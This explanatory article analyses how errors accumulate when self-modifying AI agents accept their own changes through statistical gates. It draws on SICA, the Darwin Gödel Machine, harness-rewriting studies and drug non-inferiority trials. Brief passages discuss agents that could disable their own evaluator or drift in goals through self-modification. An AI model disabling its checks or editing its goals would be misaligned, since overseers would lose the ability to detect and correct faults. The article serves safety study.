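# How errors accumulate when an AI system modifies itself and each change must pass a test

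## Self-modifying systems and the gate that checks each change

A self-modifying AI system changes the prompts, program code or weights (the learned numbers of its neural network) that govern its own behaviour. The idea is decades old, but it became practical when language models learned to write working code, because the software that turns a model into an agent is also code, and an agent that can edit files can edit that software. Most systems of 2025 and 2026 leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the *harness*. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for the layer of tools, memory, permissions and execution loops that surrounds a language model and lets it carry out long tasks.

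Some of the changes such a system proposes help, and many don't. Engineers who tune a harness by hand have the same problem. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a Google paper, cites audits of dozens of human-maintained releases in which manual tuning often stalled or broke tasks that had worked before. So each change has to pass a test before the system adopts it. The test covers a limited number of tasks and is sometimes wrong, so a system that tests hundreds of changes has hundreds of chances to keep a bad one. A bad change that is kept stays in place because the next change builds on it.

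### The loop

The version of the system now in use is the *incumbent*. A *proposer*, often the incumbent itself, reads records of past failures and writes a changed version, the *candidate*. A *gate* runs the candidate on a set of tasks, compares its results with the incumbent's, and accepts or rejects it. An accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent, and the next proposal starts from it. If the candidate is rejected, the incumbent stays and the proposer tries again. *RRSI* (2026) finds that most methods that rewrite harnesses follow this pattern, and that they usually take the shortcut of testing candidates on the same tasks whose failures the proposer has just read.

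Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built SICA, a simple version of the loop in which a coding agent written in Python edits its own code. The language models inside it (mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet) stay fixed, but it can change its prompts, tools, sub-agents and control logic. At first, SICA could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. During the run it wrote tools for changing a few lines at a time and, at the ninth iteration, a tool for finding where a name is defined in a large codebase.

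After every change, SICA runs the new version on several benchmarks. One is a fixed random sample of 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported problems in real Python projects, where the project's own tests decide whether a fix works. SICA combines the results into a single number, with half the weight on benchmark score and a quarter each on money and time. The version with the highest number so far writes the next one. This selection is the only gate, and it doesn't check whether the leader's margin is larger than chance would produce. Because the number includes money and time, a version can also rank higher without solving more problems. Under the formula, saving 30 seconds per problem offsets a five-point fall in the benchmark score.

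Over 15 iterations, the share of SWE-bench questions solved rose from 17% to 53%, at a cost of about $7,000 in model calls. The scores fluctuated along the way, with iterations 12 to 15 scoring 44%, 27%, 53% and 51% on the same 50 questions. Because each version has only one score, we can't tell whether iteration 13 contained a bad edit or whether the same agent would have scored ten points higher on a second run.

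*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a deliberately looser gate. The name alludes to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. This system also edits its own Python code around a frozen model, but it keeps an archive of past versions instead of a single incumbent. A new version enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become the parent of the next version, but every version has some chance. To save money, the system tests in stages. Each version is tested on 10 SWE-bench tasks, then on 50 more if it passes. Only the top two performers continue to a total of 200 tasks, and only if they solve more than 40%. The researchers set the 40% cutoff by rule of thumb after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were.

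They keep weak versions because a weak version can have strong descendants. In the SWE-bench run, two versions in the line that led to the best agent scored below their parents before the line recovered. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to steer the search. The same agent scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark, at 30.7%, but this was still a real gain over the initial 14.2%. Some drop is to be expected when an agent is chosen for having the highest score on a set of 50 tasks.

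### Harnesses that rewrite themselves in 2026

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed model reads groups of its own failures on one set of tasks and proposes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one pattern of failure. The gate tests every edit on those tasks and on a held-out set whose records the model never sees. It accepts an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. All three models tested ended with a better harness than they started with on all three benchmarks. For instance, MiniMax M2.5 went from 42.2% to 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

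The rule works on raw counts, so one additional pass is enough to satisfy it. Some of the reported gains are about that size. GLM-5's held-out pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success across 33 tasks attempted twice each. The published algorithm also merges edits that pass in the same round and makes the merged harness the new incumbent without first testing the combination.

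The Google paper put tighter limits on what could change. A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌研究发现AI智能体可自我改进运行框架，成功率提升但整体重写Token成本近10倍* (2026), describes a 142-line harness in four modules. Each round may alter one module, and the change is kept only if it passes a validation set under a cap on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that users pay for). With the model Gemini 3.8 Flash, success on 40 SWE-bench Lite tasks not used in the search rose from 5.0% (2 tasks) to 40.0% (16 tasks). A variant that could rewrite the whole harness solved one more task, reaching 42.5%, but used nearly ten times as many tokens.

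Some self-modifying systems have no performance gate. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) adopts each new harness once it passes a few engineering checks, such as completing a task run with a mock model, and never compares old and new scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, starting from 49 lines of code, still gained about five points on held-out tasks in five rounds, so a capable model can make some progress without a performance gate. Under the same procedure, GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting point, and the procedure could not detect the decline.

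When a self-modifying system has a gate, the system usually cannot change it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition, under which a candidate may revise its own internal checks but never the final assessment that scores it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can modify more of itself than most such systems, including the procedure it uses to propose changes. But the researchers kept the evaluation fixed and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

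### How luck gets past a gate

A test set of 40 benchmark questions is a *sample* that stands in for the *population*, all the tasks the system will meet in use. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore count a change as fit for adoption only if it raises expected performance over the whole range of user tasks. The gate can measure only the score on the sample, which differs from that expected performance by *sampling noise*. A different draw of questions would have given a different score, and a second run on the same questions might too, because language models answer with some randomness.

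Suppose an incumbent and a candidate are equally good, each able to solve half of the population of questions. On a test of 40 questions, they get the same result on 30 and differ on 10. Each system is equally likely to be the one that got any of those ten right, so the candidate wins six or more of them with probability 386/1024, or 38%. A gate that keeps whichever system scores higher will therefore accept the candidate more than a third of the time, even though it is no better. The apparent gain can also be large. If the candidate wins seven of the ten and both systems solve 15 of the other 30, the scores are 22 against 18, or 55% against 45%. The candidate leads by at least that much 17% of the time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that the score used to decide what to keep is also the score logged as progress, so this ten-point lead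 would be recorded as a real improvement.

A statistical test makes the gate stricter. It accepts the candidate only if the results would be improbable under the *null hypothesis*, which here is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Accepting a candidate that is no better is a *false acceptance*. The *error level* is the highest probability of false acceptance that the designer will tolerate in one test, commonly 5%. In the example, a 5% level requires nine wins out of ten, because a candidate only as good as the incumbent would still win eight or more by luck 5.5% of the time.

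A stricter gate also rejects more candidates that really are better. The test's *power* is the probability that the gate accepts such a candidate. Suppose a candidate solves ten percentage points more of the population than the incumbent does, and so wins on average seven out of ten of the questions on which they differ. The table gives both probabilities for the 40-question test and for a 400-question test with 100 differing questions.

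| Test set | Gate accepts if the candidate wins | Chance of accepting an equal candidate | Chance of accepting one that is 10 points better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 questions, 10 differ | 6 or more | 38% | 85% |
| 40 questions, 10 differ | 9 or more | 1% | 15% |
| 400 questions, 100 differ | 51 or more | 46% | over 99% |
| 400 questions, 100 differ | 59 or more | 4% | 99% |

With 40 questions, the strict gate rejects most of the good changes as well as the bad ones. More questions solve that problem, but only for a gate with a threshold. The keep-if-better gate accepts an equal candidate slightly more often with 400 questions than with 40, because it rejects ties and ties become rarer. A larger test does help it reject candidates that are clearly worse, and it shrinks the false gains. Adding a second task set gives little extra protection. If an equal candidate differs from the incumbent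 on ten tasks in each of two independent sets, the rule in *Self-Harness* accepts it about 33% of the time, compared with 38% for a single set.

The same arithmetic can show that luck is an unlikely explanation. In the Google experiment, the harness went from solving 2 of 40 tasks to solving 16. Even if the new harness had failed both tasks the old one solved, it would have won 16 of the 18 tasks on which they differed. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 18 tosses less than once in a thousand tries. Early gains from a bare-bones harness are often this clear. The gate is more likely to err later, when the obvious improvements are in place and a typical candidate is only a little better or worse than the incumbent.

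A loop also gives luck more openings than a single comparison does. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, trace false acceptances to three sources:

- **Choosing the best of several candidates.** The top scorer in a group tends to be one whose score luck has inflated.
- **Testing many times.** Every test carries some chance of error, so the chance of at least one false acceptance grows with the number of tests.
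- **Adaptive reuse.** When earlier results on a test set shape later candidates, those candidates can come to fit its particular questions without getting any better on the population.

SICA has all three. It picks the best of all versions so far, repeats this choice at each iteration, and scores every version on the same 50 SWE-bench questions. The agent can read earlier results on those questions before it writes the next version. Drawing fresh questions every round would remove the adaptive reuse but not the other two.

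## How the risk adds up over many updates

A gate that rarely errs on a single change can still be almost certain to err somewhere in a long run. A *harmful acceptance* is the acceptance of a candidate that is strictly worse than the incumbent. (False acceptances also include changes that make no difference.) An update here means one pass through the loop, in which the gate accepts or rejects one proposal. Let r be the probability that the next update brings a harmful acceptance, given that the run has had none so far. The system gets through the first update unharmed with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r) × (1 − r), and through N of them with probability (1 − r)^N. So:

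chance of at least one harmful acceptance in N updates = 1 − (1 − r)^N

| Risk per update (r) | 10 updates | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | practically 100% |

When N × r is small, the chance of at least one harmful acceptance in N updates is close to N × r. When N × r reaches one, the chance is about 63%, whether from 100 updates at 1% or 1,000 at 0.1%. At 1% per update, the chance is 14% over 15 iterations, the length of SICA's run, and 55% over 80, the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Keeping the chance below 5% over 1,000 updates requires an r of about one in 20,000.

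If r is instead the rate of false acceptances, the formula gives the *run-level error*, the probability of at least one false acceptance in the whole run.

### What the per-update risk is made of

A harmful change is accepted only if the system proposes it and the gate misses it, so r is the share of proposals that are harmful multiplied by the gate's miss rate. If 10% of proposals are harmful and the gate misses 5% of those, r is 0.5%, and the chance of accepting at least one harmful change in 200 proposals is about 63%. Making the proposer careful enough to halve the share of harmful proposals would halve r, just as making the gate strict enough to halve its miss rate would.

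A 5% miss rate is realistic for a small test. In the previous section's 40-question example, the gate that keeps whichever system scores higher accepts about 5% of candidates that are ten percentage points worse than the incumbent, and 17% of those that are five points worse.

The share of accepted changes that are harmful depends on how many good changes the gate accepts, as well as on r. The table covers 200 proposals at two stages of a run. At both stages, 10% of proposals are harmful and the gate accepts 5% of proposals that don't improve the system. Early on, there are many improvements to find and the gate accepts half of them. Later, few remain, and they are so small that the gate accepts only 15%.

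| | Better | No different | Worse | Share of accepted changes that are worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early: proposed | 60 | 120 | 20 | |
| Early: accepted on average | 30 | 6 | 1 | 2.7% |
| Late: proposed | 4 | 176 | 20 | |
| Late: accepted on average | 0.6 | 8.8 | 1 | 9.6% |

The run-level risk is the same in both stages. But in the late stage the system adopts more harmful changes than useful ones, and the harmful share of accepted changes is nearly the 10% among the raw proposals. The gate is then hardly better than picking changes at random, so a sensible designer would stop the run or use a bigger test.

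Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, measured the accumulation on a problem small enough that they knew the true effect of every change. Their system picks one of seven settings for a numerical integration routine, and its score is the share of 36 test functions that the routine integrates accurately enough. In each of 40 rounds, it considers a nearby setting and adopts it if it does better on eight randomly drawn functions. Of 2,000 runs, 76.5% accepted at least one change that was no improvement, and all of those accepted at least one that was strictly worse. A constant risk of about 3.6% per round would produce the same total. When the researchers made the accuracy requirement ten times stricter, the same gate accepted no change that wasn't an improvement in 2,000 runs. So r depends on the task and the proposed changes as well as on the gate.

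### Adding up risks that are not independent

In the formula, r is conditional on no failure having occurred so far. Designers usually know something weaker, such as an overall error rate for each test. They can then use the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of the individual failures. A run with three harmful acceptances counts once towards the probability of at least one failure, but three times in the sum. The sum can therefore overestimate that probability but never underestimate it, however the failures depend on one another.

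Adding the risks of ten updates at 1% each gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with 9.6% from the formula. For 100 updates at 1% each, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can be higher. The bound is exact when no two failures can occur in the same run.

Each change a self-modifying system accepts alters what it proposes next, so the tests in a run are almost never independent. Wu and colleagues limit the run-level error with the union bound, which adds up the error rates of the individual tests and holds even when the tests are dependent. Their proof does require each test to keep its stated error rate given everything that happened before it began, including how the proposer arrived at the candidate. Adaptive reuse of a benchmark can break that condition, and then the individual error rates in the sum are wrong.

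The risk can also change from one update to the next. Suppose update k carries risk r_k, again conditional on a clean record. The probability of never accepting a harmful change is then the product of all the terms (1 − r_k). For small risks, 1 − r_k is close to e^(−r_k), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the risks. The probability of a clean record goes to zero if that sum grows without limit, but stays above zero if the sum is finite and every r_k is below 1. The table compares three cases that all start at a risk of 1%.

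| Risk at update k | After 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 1 million | With no end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 0.01/k | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 13.4% | 100% |
| 0.01/k² | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

If the kth update has a 0.01/k risk of failure, the risk of each update shrinks towards zero, but failure is still certain eventually because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. If the risk is 0.01/k² instead, the risks of all the updates add up to about 1.64%, and most of that comes from the first update.

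If the risks of all the updates add up to a finite sum, harmful acceptances eventually stop, and the chance of never having one is above zero, though it can be very small. A gate with a 5% risk on each of its first 100 updates and none afterwards meets this condition, yet it has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one harmful update. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) defines bounded risk by this condition, but overstates the guarantee by describing a system that meets it as almost surely safe over infinitely many steps.

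The condition also matters less when the length of the run is known, because then only the total risk over that run has to be small. Risks of 0.01/k take about 10^43 updates to add up to one, far more than any system will make. Keeping the total small still gets demanding as the updates accumulate. Under 0.01/k², the thousandth update may carry a risk of only one in 100 million. There are several ways to divide a finite total among the updates, and all of them make the gate less able to accept good changes.

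### Gates that make the same mistake every time

Two gates can each miss 1% of harmful proposals on average but differ in how likely they are to let at least one through. If the first gate's errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 harmful proposals. The second gate has a 1% chance of having a defect that makes it accept every harmful proposal, and otherwise it works perfectly. Its chance of accepting at least one is therefore only 1%, but if it has the defect, it accepts all 100.

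Both gates have the same average miss rate and the same expected number of harmful acceptances, which is one, but their failures cluster differently. The second gate has a 1% chance of missing the first harmful proposal. If it catches that proposal, we know it isn't blind, and the risk on the remaining 99 is zero. The formula 1 − (1 − r)^N gives the wrong answer here only if someone uses the average miss rate instead of the conditional one.

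Most real tests probably fall between missing each harmful change independently and missing either all of them or none. Suppose a test has a 0.5% chance of missing every harmful change, and otherwise misses each one independently with a probability of 0.5%. Its average miss rate is about 1%, and the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 harmful changes is about 40%.

The tests applied to successive updates can easily share a blind spot by accident. A harm that affects none of SICA's benchmark questions will go unnoticed from the first iteration to the fifteenth, and longer runs on the same tests won't reveal it.

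Repeating a test adds little if each repeat misses the same harmful candidates. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the gate misses 1% of harmful candidates and accepts all harmless ones. After one pass, the probability that the candidate is harmful falls to about one in 900. A second pass lowers it to about one in 90,000 if the second check's misses are independent of the first's. If both checks miss the same candidates, the probability stays at one in 900 however many times the candidate passes. Running several copies of the same checking model has the same problem, to the extent that the copies share their mistakes. A different kind of test helps more, and so does deliberately planting a fault to see whether the gate catches it. Catching it shows that the gate can detect at least some faults of that kind.

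### From the chance of failure to the size of the damage

An accepted fault can make later faults more likely. For instance, it might damage the code that diagnoses failures, so that the proposer writes worse edits from then on. This doesn't change the chance of accepting at least one harmful edit, because the formula for that chance concerns only the first, but it can greatly change how many follow.

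In the earlier example of 200 proposals at 0.5% each, the expected number of harmful acceptances is one. If the first harmful acceptance raises the risk of every later update tenfold, to 5%, the expected total rises to 4.3. If it disables the gate, so that every later harmful proposal is accepted, the expected total rises to 8. These averages include the 37% of runs with no harmful acceptances. If the gate is disabled in the other 63%, those runs average about 13 harmful acceptances each.

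This is a good reason to keep the evaluator out of the system's reach, as most current designs do. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) contrasts systems that adapt particular components inside a fixed learning framework with agents that can rewrite any part of their design. Agents that can rewrite any part of themselves could also disable the gate. A change of goals could have a similar effect even if the gate stays intact. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that small differences in how AIs decide to change themselves can lead to large differences in what they end up pursuing.

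When losses simply add up, expected damage is the expected number of harmful acceptances multiplied by the average damage from each, whether or not the failures are independent. The two gates in the previous example then have equal expected damage, even though their chances of any failure differ. If a single harmful acceptance is disastrous, the gate with independent misses is about 63 times as likely to cause a disaster. The gate that might be blind is more dangerous if the system can absorb a few bad changes but not twenty.

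In the integration experiment, false acceptances were common under the careless gate but lowered the final score only slightly. The runs started from a score of 47.2%. The careless gate made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs and finished at 75.8% on average. A strict gate made none in 2,000 runs and finished at 77.7%, less than two points higher, but used about nine times as many evaluations. The proposer could always move back to a better setting later, which must have limited the damage.

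Wu and colleagues also simulated runs of 40 rounds with a mixture of helpful, neutral and harmful changes. If every round had tested a neutral change at exactly the 5% level, 87% of runs would have contained a false acceptance. The actual figure was 3.35% to 3.95%, depending on the setting, because many proposals were clearly good or bad and the test was conservative. A stricter gate that limited the error over the whole run reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%, but at least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only errors were accepting changes with no effect. Even without the stricter gate, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. The stricter gate also led to lower average performance because it rejected more useful changes.

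On this evidence, keeping the run-level error low can mean giving up a lot to prevent very little damage. But the simulations contain no catastrophes. Where a single bad change could do irreversible harm, the relevant measure is the chance of even one, and the average is of little use.

### Early statements of the argument and the replies to it

People worried about accumulating errors before there were any working self-modifying agents. Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter on AI in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (draft dated August 2006), discusses the problem using chip design as an example. Because engineers can't repair a chip after it ships, they prove parts of the design correct, with a person guiding the proof and software checking each step. A machine-checked proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer, so an AI that could verify changes to its own code this way might remain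 "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications.

Yudkowsky later showed that over a billion self-modifications, a fixed, independent chance of failure at each one makes at least one failure nearly certain, unless that chance is extraordinarily small. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a failure chance of about one in 100 billion per modification, and sampling alone can't realistically establish a rate that low. Yudkowsky therefore considered statistical tests unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to the code that represents the system's goals.

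In 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) modelled agents that approve a successor only after proving that it meets their standards. They described the model as theoretical and far removed from how a real AI would work, and they left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities. A follow-up by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), examined how an agent could reason reliably about its own future versions.

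Requiring a proof for each change still leaves some risk. If the axioms are true and the checker is sound, no false theorem gets through, however many changes the system makes. But if an axiom is false, every proof that relies on it is suspect. A gate based on proof therefore resembles the gate with a 1% chance of missing every bad change. Its risk need not grow with the number of updates, but its failures could come all at once.

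Critics of the argument disputed the assumption of a fixed, independent risk. One reply was that the risk might fall quickly with each update. If the risks run 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they add up to just over 1%, however long the run. This meets the finite-sum condition, but leaves open what would make each change ten times safer than the last. Another reply was that a flaw in the way a system judges its own changes is either present or absent, so the failures can't be independent. A clean record is then evidence against the flaw only if the flaw would have shown up by now. Suppose the probability of a flaw starts at 50%. Ten clean updates cut it to about 10% if the flaw would spoil one update in five, but barely change it if the flaw would spoil one in a thousand.

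A more mathematical reply used the idea of a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. The system gets a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a failure from which it never recovers. If no change lowers the expected score, a system that starts at 0.95 has at least a 95% chance of never reaching zero, even though every change carries some risk. The expected score stays at 0.95 or above, and since no score can exceed 1, the chance that the score is still above zero must be at least 95%. The argument is correct, but nobody has such a score, or a test that can guarantee its expected value never falls.

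The most practical objection is that later versions can find and repair earlier mistakes. Suppose new faults enter at 0.5% per proposal, and each fault has a 5% chance per proposal of being found and removed, for example by rolling back to an older version. A fault then lasts about 20 proposals, and the system has roughly a 10% chance of having one at any moment. The chance that it has *ever* had a fault still approaches 100%, but this hardly matters when the faults are ordinary losses of performance.

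The defenders answered that a bug in the part of the system that judges changes may lead it to label other bugs as improvements, and then nothing would prompt the system to look for the original one. This seems right for only some faults. The next test can detect a drop in a benchmark score, but it may miss a change in the system's goals or damage to the test itself. If tests miss one fault in ten, each proposal has a 0.05% chance of adding a fault that is never removed, and after 2,000 proposals the chance of carrying at least one is again 63%.

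## Choosing what counts as harm and which version to compare against

The calculations so far assumed a definition of "harmful". A designer has to choose that definition before running any test, by deciding whether a candidate must be shown to be better, how large a loss is tolerable, and which earlier version the candidate has to match. Poor choices here can do more damage than a loose error level. For example, a system can pass 40 tests in a row with no statistical errors and still end up much worse than it started.

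### The burden of proof

Some gates accept a candidate only if the results show that it is better, while others accept it unless the results show that it is worse. When the test is weak, the first kind tends to reject real improvements and the second kind tends to accept harmful changes. Under the first rule, the error level caps the rate of false acceptance, however small the test. Under the second, the gate accepts every harmful candidate whose harm the test fails to detect. The rate at which it accepts harmful candidates is therefore one minus the test's power to detect harm, and nothing in the design keeps that rate low.

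The table applies both rules at the 5% level to the two test sets from the first section. The incumbent and candidate differ on 10 of 40 questions in one set and 100 of 400 in the other. One rule accepts a candidate only if it wins at least 9 of the 10 (or 59 of the 100), and the other rejects a candidate only if it loses at least that many.

| Test set | Candidate's true loss | Acceptance rate if the gate demands proof of improvement | Acceptance rate if the gate demands proof of harm |
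| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 questions | 2 points | 0.5% | 98% |
| 40 questions | 10 points | 0.01% | 85% |
| 400 questions | 2 points | 0.6% | 82% |
| 400 questions | 10 points | practically 0% | 0.7% |

Under the lenient rule, a developer can get more changes accepted just by running a smaller test. Xu's self-evolving harnesses are close to the extreme case, because their engineering checks have almost no power to detect a drop in performance.

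The strict gate requires proof that a change raises the score, so it rejects most good changes when the test is small. It also cannot accept a change that halves the cost of a task but leaves the score unchanged.

### The margin

Drug regulators met the same difficulty with treatments that are safer or cheaper than the standard one but not more effective. They addressed it with the *non-inferiority trial*, which must show that the new drug is not worse than the standard by more than a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. The burden of proof stays on the new drug, so it fails if the trial is too small to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

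A large trial can still be too insensitive to tell an effective therapy from an ineffective one. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials, explains that such a trial will probably fail to show superiority but may well show non-inferiority, because the two groups come out alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A gate for AI systems becomes less sensitive in a similar way if both versions always solve many of its tasks, or if its grader marks some answers more or less at random.

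Choosing the width of the margin is mostly a trade-off between allowing more harm and doing more testing. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) gives the example of a standard antibiotic that cures 80% of patients. With a 15-point margin, a trial of 300 patients has a 90% chance of passing an equally good drug, but also an 18% chance of passing one that cures only 70%, which would leave 50% more patients uncured. With a 10-point margin, the same 90% chance requires 672 patients. For a gate, the number of test questions grows quickly as the margin narrows. If two equally good versions differ on a quarter of all questions, a 90% chance of showing at the 5% level that the candidate is no more than five points worse requires about 860 questions, and a half-point margin requires about 86,000.

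Even a half-point margin can allow a large loss when the gate applies it repeatedly. If each accepted change can lower the score by 0.5 points, 40 of them can lower it by 20, enough to take a system from 70% to 50%. The error level doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the acceptance of candidates that are worse by more than the margin. Accepting a candidate that is 0.4 points worse is a harmful acceptance in the sense used so far, but the gate is designed to allow it.

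So a test should allow a margin for loss only when the change brings some other benefit. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found a substantial number that tolerated a loss with no clear benefit in return, including comparisons of coronary stents from different manufacturers. A margin of half a point may be justified for a cheaper harness, but not for one that is merely different.

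### Bio-creep in drug trials

A trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B. After a few generations, the newest approved drug may barely work, a decline statisticians call *bio-creep*.

Fleming illustrates the danger with three treatments for suspected fungal infection. The first was approved in the 1970s on the basis of trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second had the same success rate as the first, 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse. Success rates fell between the trials partly because the definition of persistent fever had changed. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the evidence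 for voriconazole inadequate in 2001. With a 15-point margin, however, voriconazole would have counted as non-inferior, even though every value in the interval meant it was worse than the second drug. A fourth drug could then have qualified by coming close to voriconazole.

It is less clear how often this happens. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials, 1,000 times for each combination of settings. The first trial tested a truly effective drug against a placebo. Each of the next ten tested a new drug against an approved one and required it to keep at least half of that drug's benefit. When every drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, at most 6% of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials cut that to 1%. When the share of patients who could respond to this type of drug shrank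 from one trial to the next, the figure reached 16.3%, and larger trials cut it only to 10.2%.

I read less reassurance in the first result than the word "rare" suggests, because the simulated rules were already careful.

A new drug became the next comparator only if its estimated benefit, traced back to the original placebo result, was larger than the current comparator's. Even so, chains that ended with an ineffective drug tended to start with an overestimate of the first drug's benefit, which made every later comparison easier to pass. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled data. Drug researchers often can't repeat that comparison because giving patients a placebo would be unethical, but the developer of a self-modifying system can store the original version and rerun it at any time.

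### Which version to compare against

Suppose a test accepts any change that lowers a single score by no more than half a point. If it compares each candidate with the most recently accepted version, the permitted losses can add up without limit. Comparing each candidate with the original version keeps the score from falling more than half a point below its starting level, apart from test errors, but doesn't protect gains. A system that has climbed from 50% to 70% could drop back to 49.5% in one accepted change.

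Comparing each candidate with the best version so far also protects the gains. But it is hard to know which version is best, because the highest recorded score is usually partly luck. A fair comparison reruns the old version on the same fresh tasks as the candidate. If there are several measures of performance, there may be no single best version, and the gate then has to compare the candidate with every version it has accepted.

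*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tests these options in simulation. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers agree on a protocol for changes in advance and then update their software without a new review each time. In the simulations, a developer proposes a new diagnostic model at every step and may propose anything, including worse models. The policy tests each proposal on patient data that arrive after the proposal, so the developer can't have fitted the model to them.

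Two measures count: *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients whom the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than five points on either and gains on at least one. A *bad approval* is the approval of a model that is not an acceptable update to every model approved before it. The simplest policies are these:

- **Blind** approves everything.
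- **Fixed** keeps the original model for good.
- **Reset** tests each candidate against the latest approved model at the 5% level.
- **Baseline** tests each candidate against the original model at the 5% level.

The other two policies control an error rate over many updates. aACP-BAC (short for "automatic algorithm change protocol" and "bad approval count") compares each candidate with every approved model, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. The fixed order lets each comparison use the candidate's full error level. A bad candidate is approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error level, however many comparisons follow. The policy keeps the sum of the candidates' error levels below 0.2 in any window of 15 steps, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in the window to 0.2. As old tests leave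 the window, later candidates can use their share of the total.

aACP-BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") uses the same comparisons but allows more risk when the model is really improving. It limits the expected number of bad approvals relative to one plus the expected number of new *benchmarks*, models that have beaten the previous benchmark in a test with no margin. Counting ordinary approvals instead would invite abuse, since a developer could alternate between two models that are each acceptable replacements for the other and collect approvals indefinitely.

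The table shows two of the simulations, each averaged over 50 runs. In the slow decline, which lasts 200 steps, every proposal is 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates. In the rise and fall, which lasts 100 steps, proposals improve for 15 steps, then alternate between worsening and improving, ten steps at a time. The figure for bad approvals is the highest average count in any window.

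| Policy | Slow decline: updates approved | Bad approvals | Final specificity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Bad approvals | Final specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 78.7% | 0 | 0 | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 0.06 | 77.8% | 42.4 | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 1.18 | 71.9% | 2.7 | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 1.0 | 0 | 78.1% | 1.9 | 0 | 79.9% |
| aACP-BABR | 0.9 | 0 | 78.2% | 1.9 | 0 | 79.9% |

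In the slow decline, each proposal is an acceptable update to the current model, so Reset loses seven points without making statistical errors. Two successive updates leave the model 1.25 points worse than the original on both measures, which a comparison with the original can catch. Baseline uses the same 5% level as Reset but loses only about one point, so the choice of reference accounts for most of the difference. In the rise and fall, Baseline does badly because almost any proposal beats the weak original model. Only the policies that compare each proposal with every previously approved model do well in both cases.

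When most proposals are good, their main drawback is that they delay improvements. This was the case in a third simulation, where the developer retrains the model on a growing body of data. aACP-BAC approved 2.2 updates on average, Reset 3.5 and Blind 38. All three finished with a specificity between 95% and 96%, but the average over the whole run was 85.8% for aACP-BAC, 87.9% for Reset and 92.8% for Blind. When a fourth simulation offered large improvements at every step, the final models were again almost equal, and the averages were 75.3% for aACP-BAC, 77.0% for Reset and 79.0% for Blind. aACP-BABR did slightly better than aACP-BAC there, at 75.7%.

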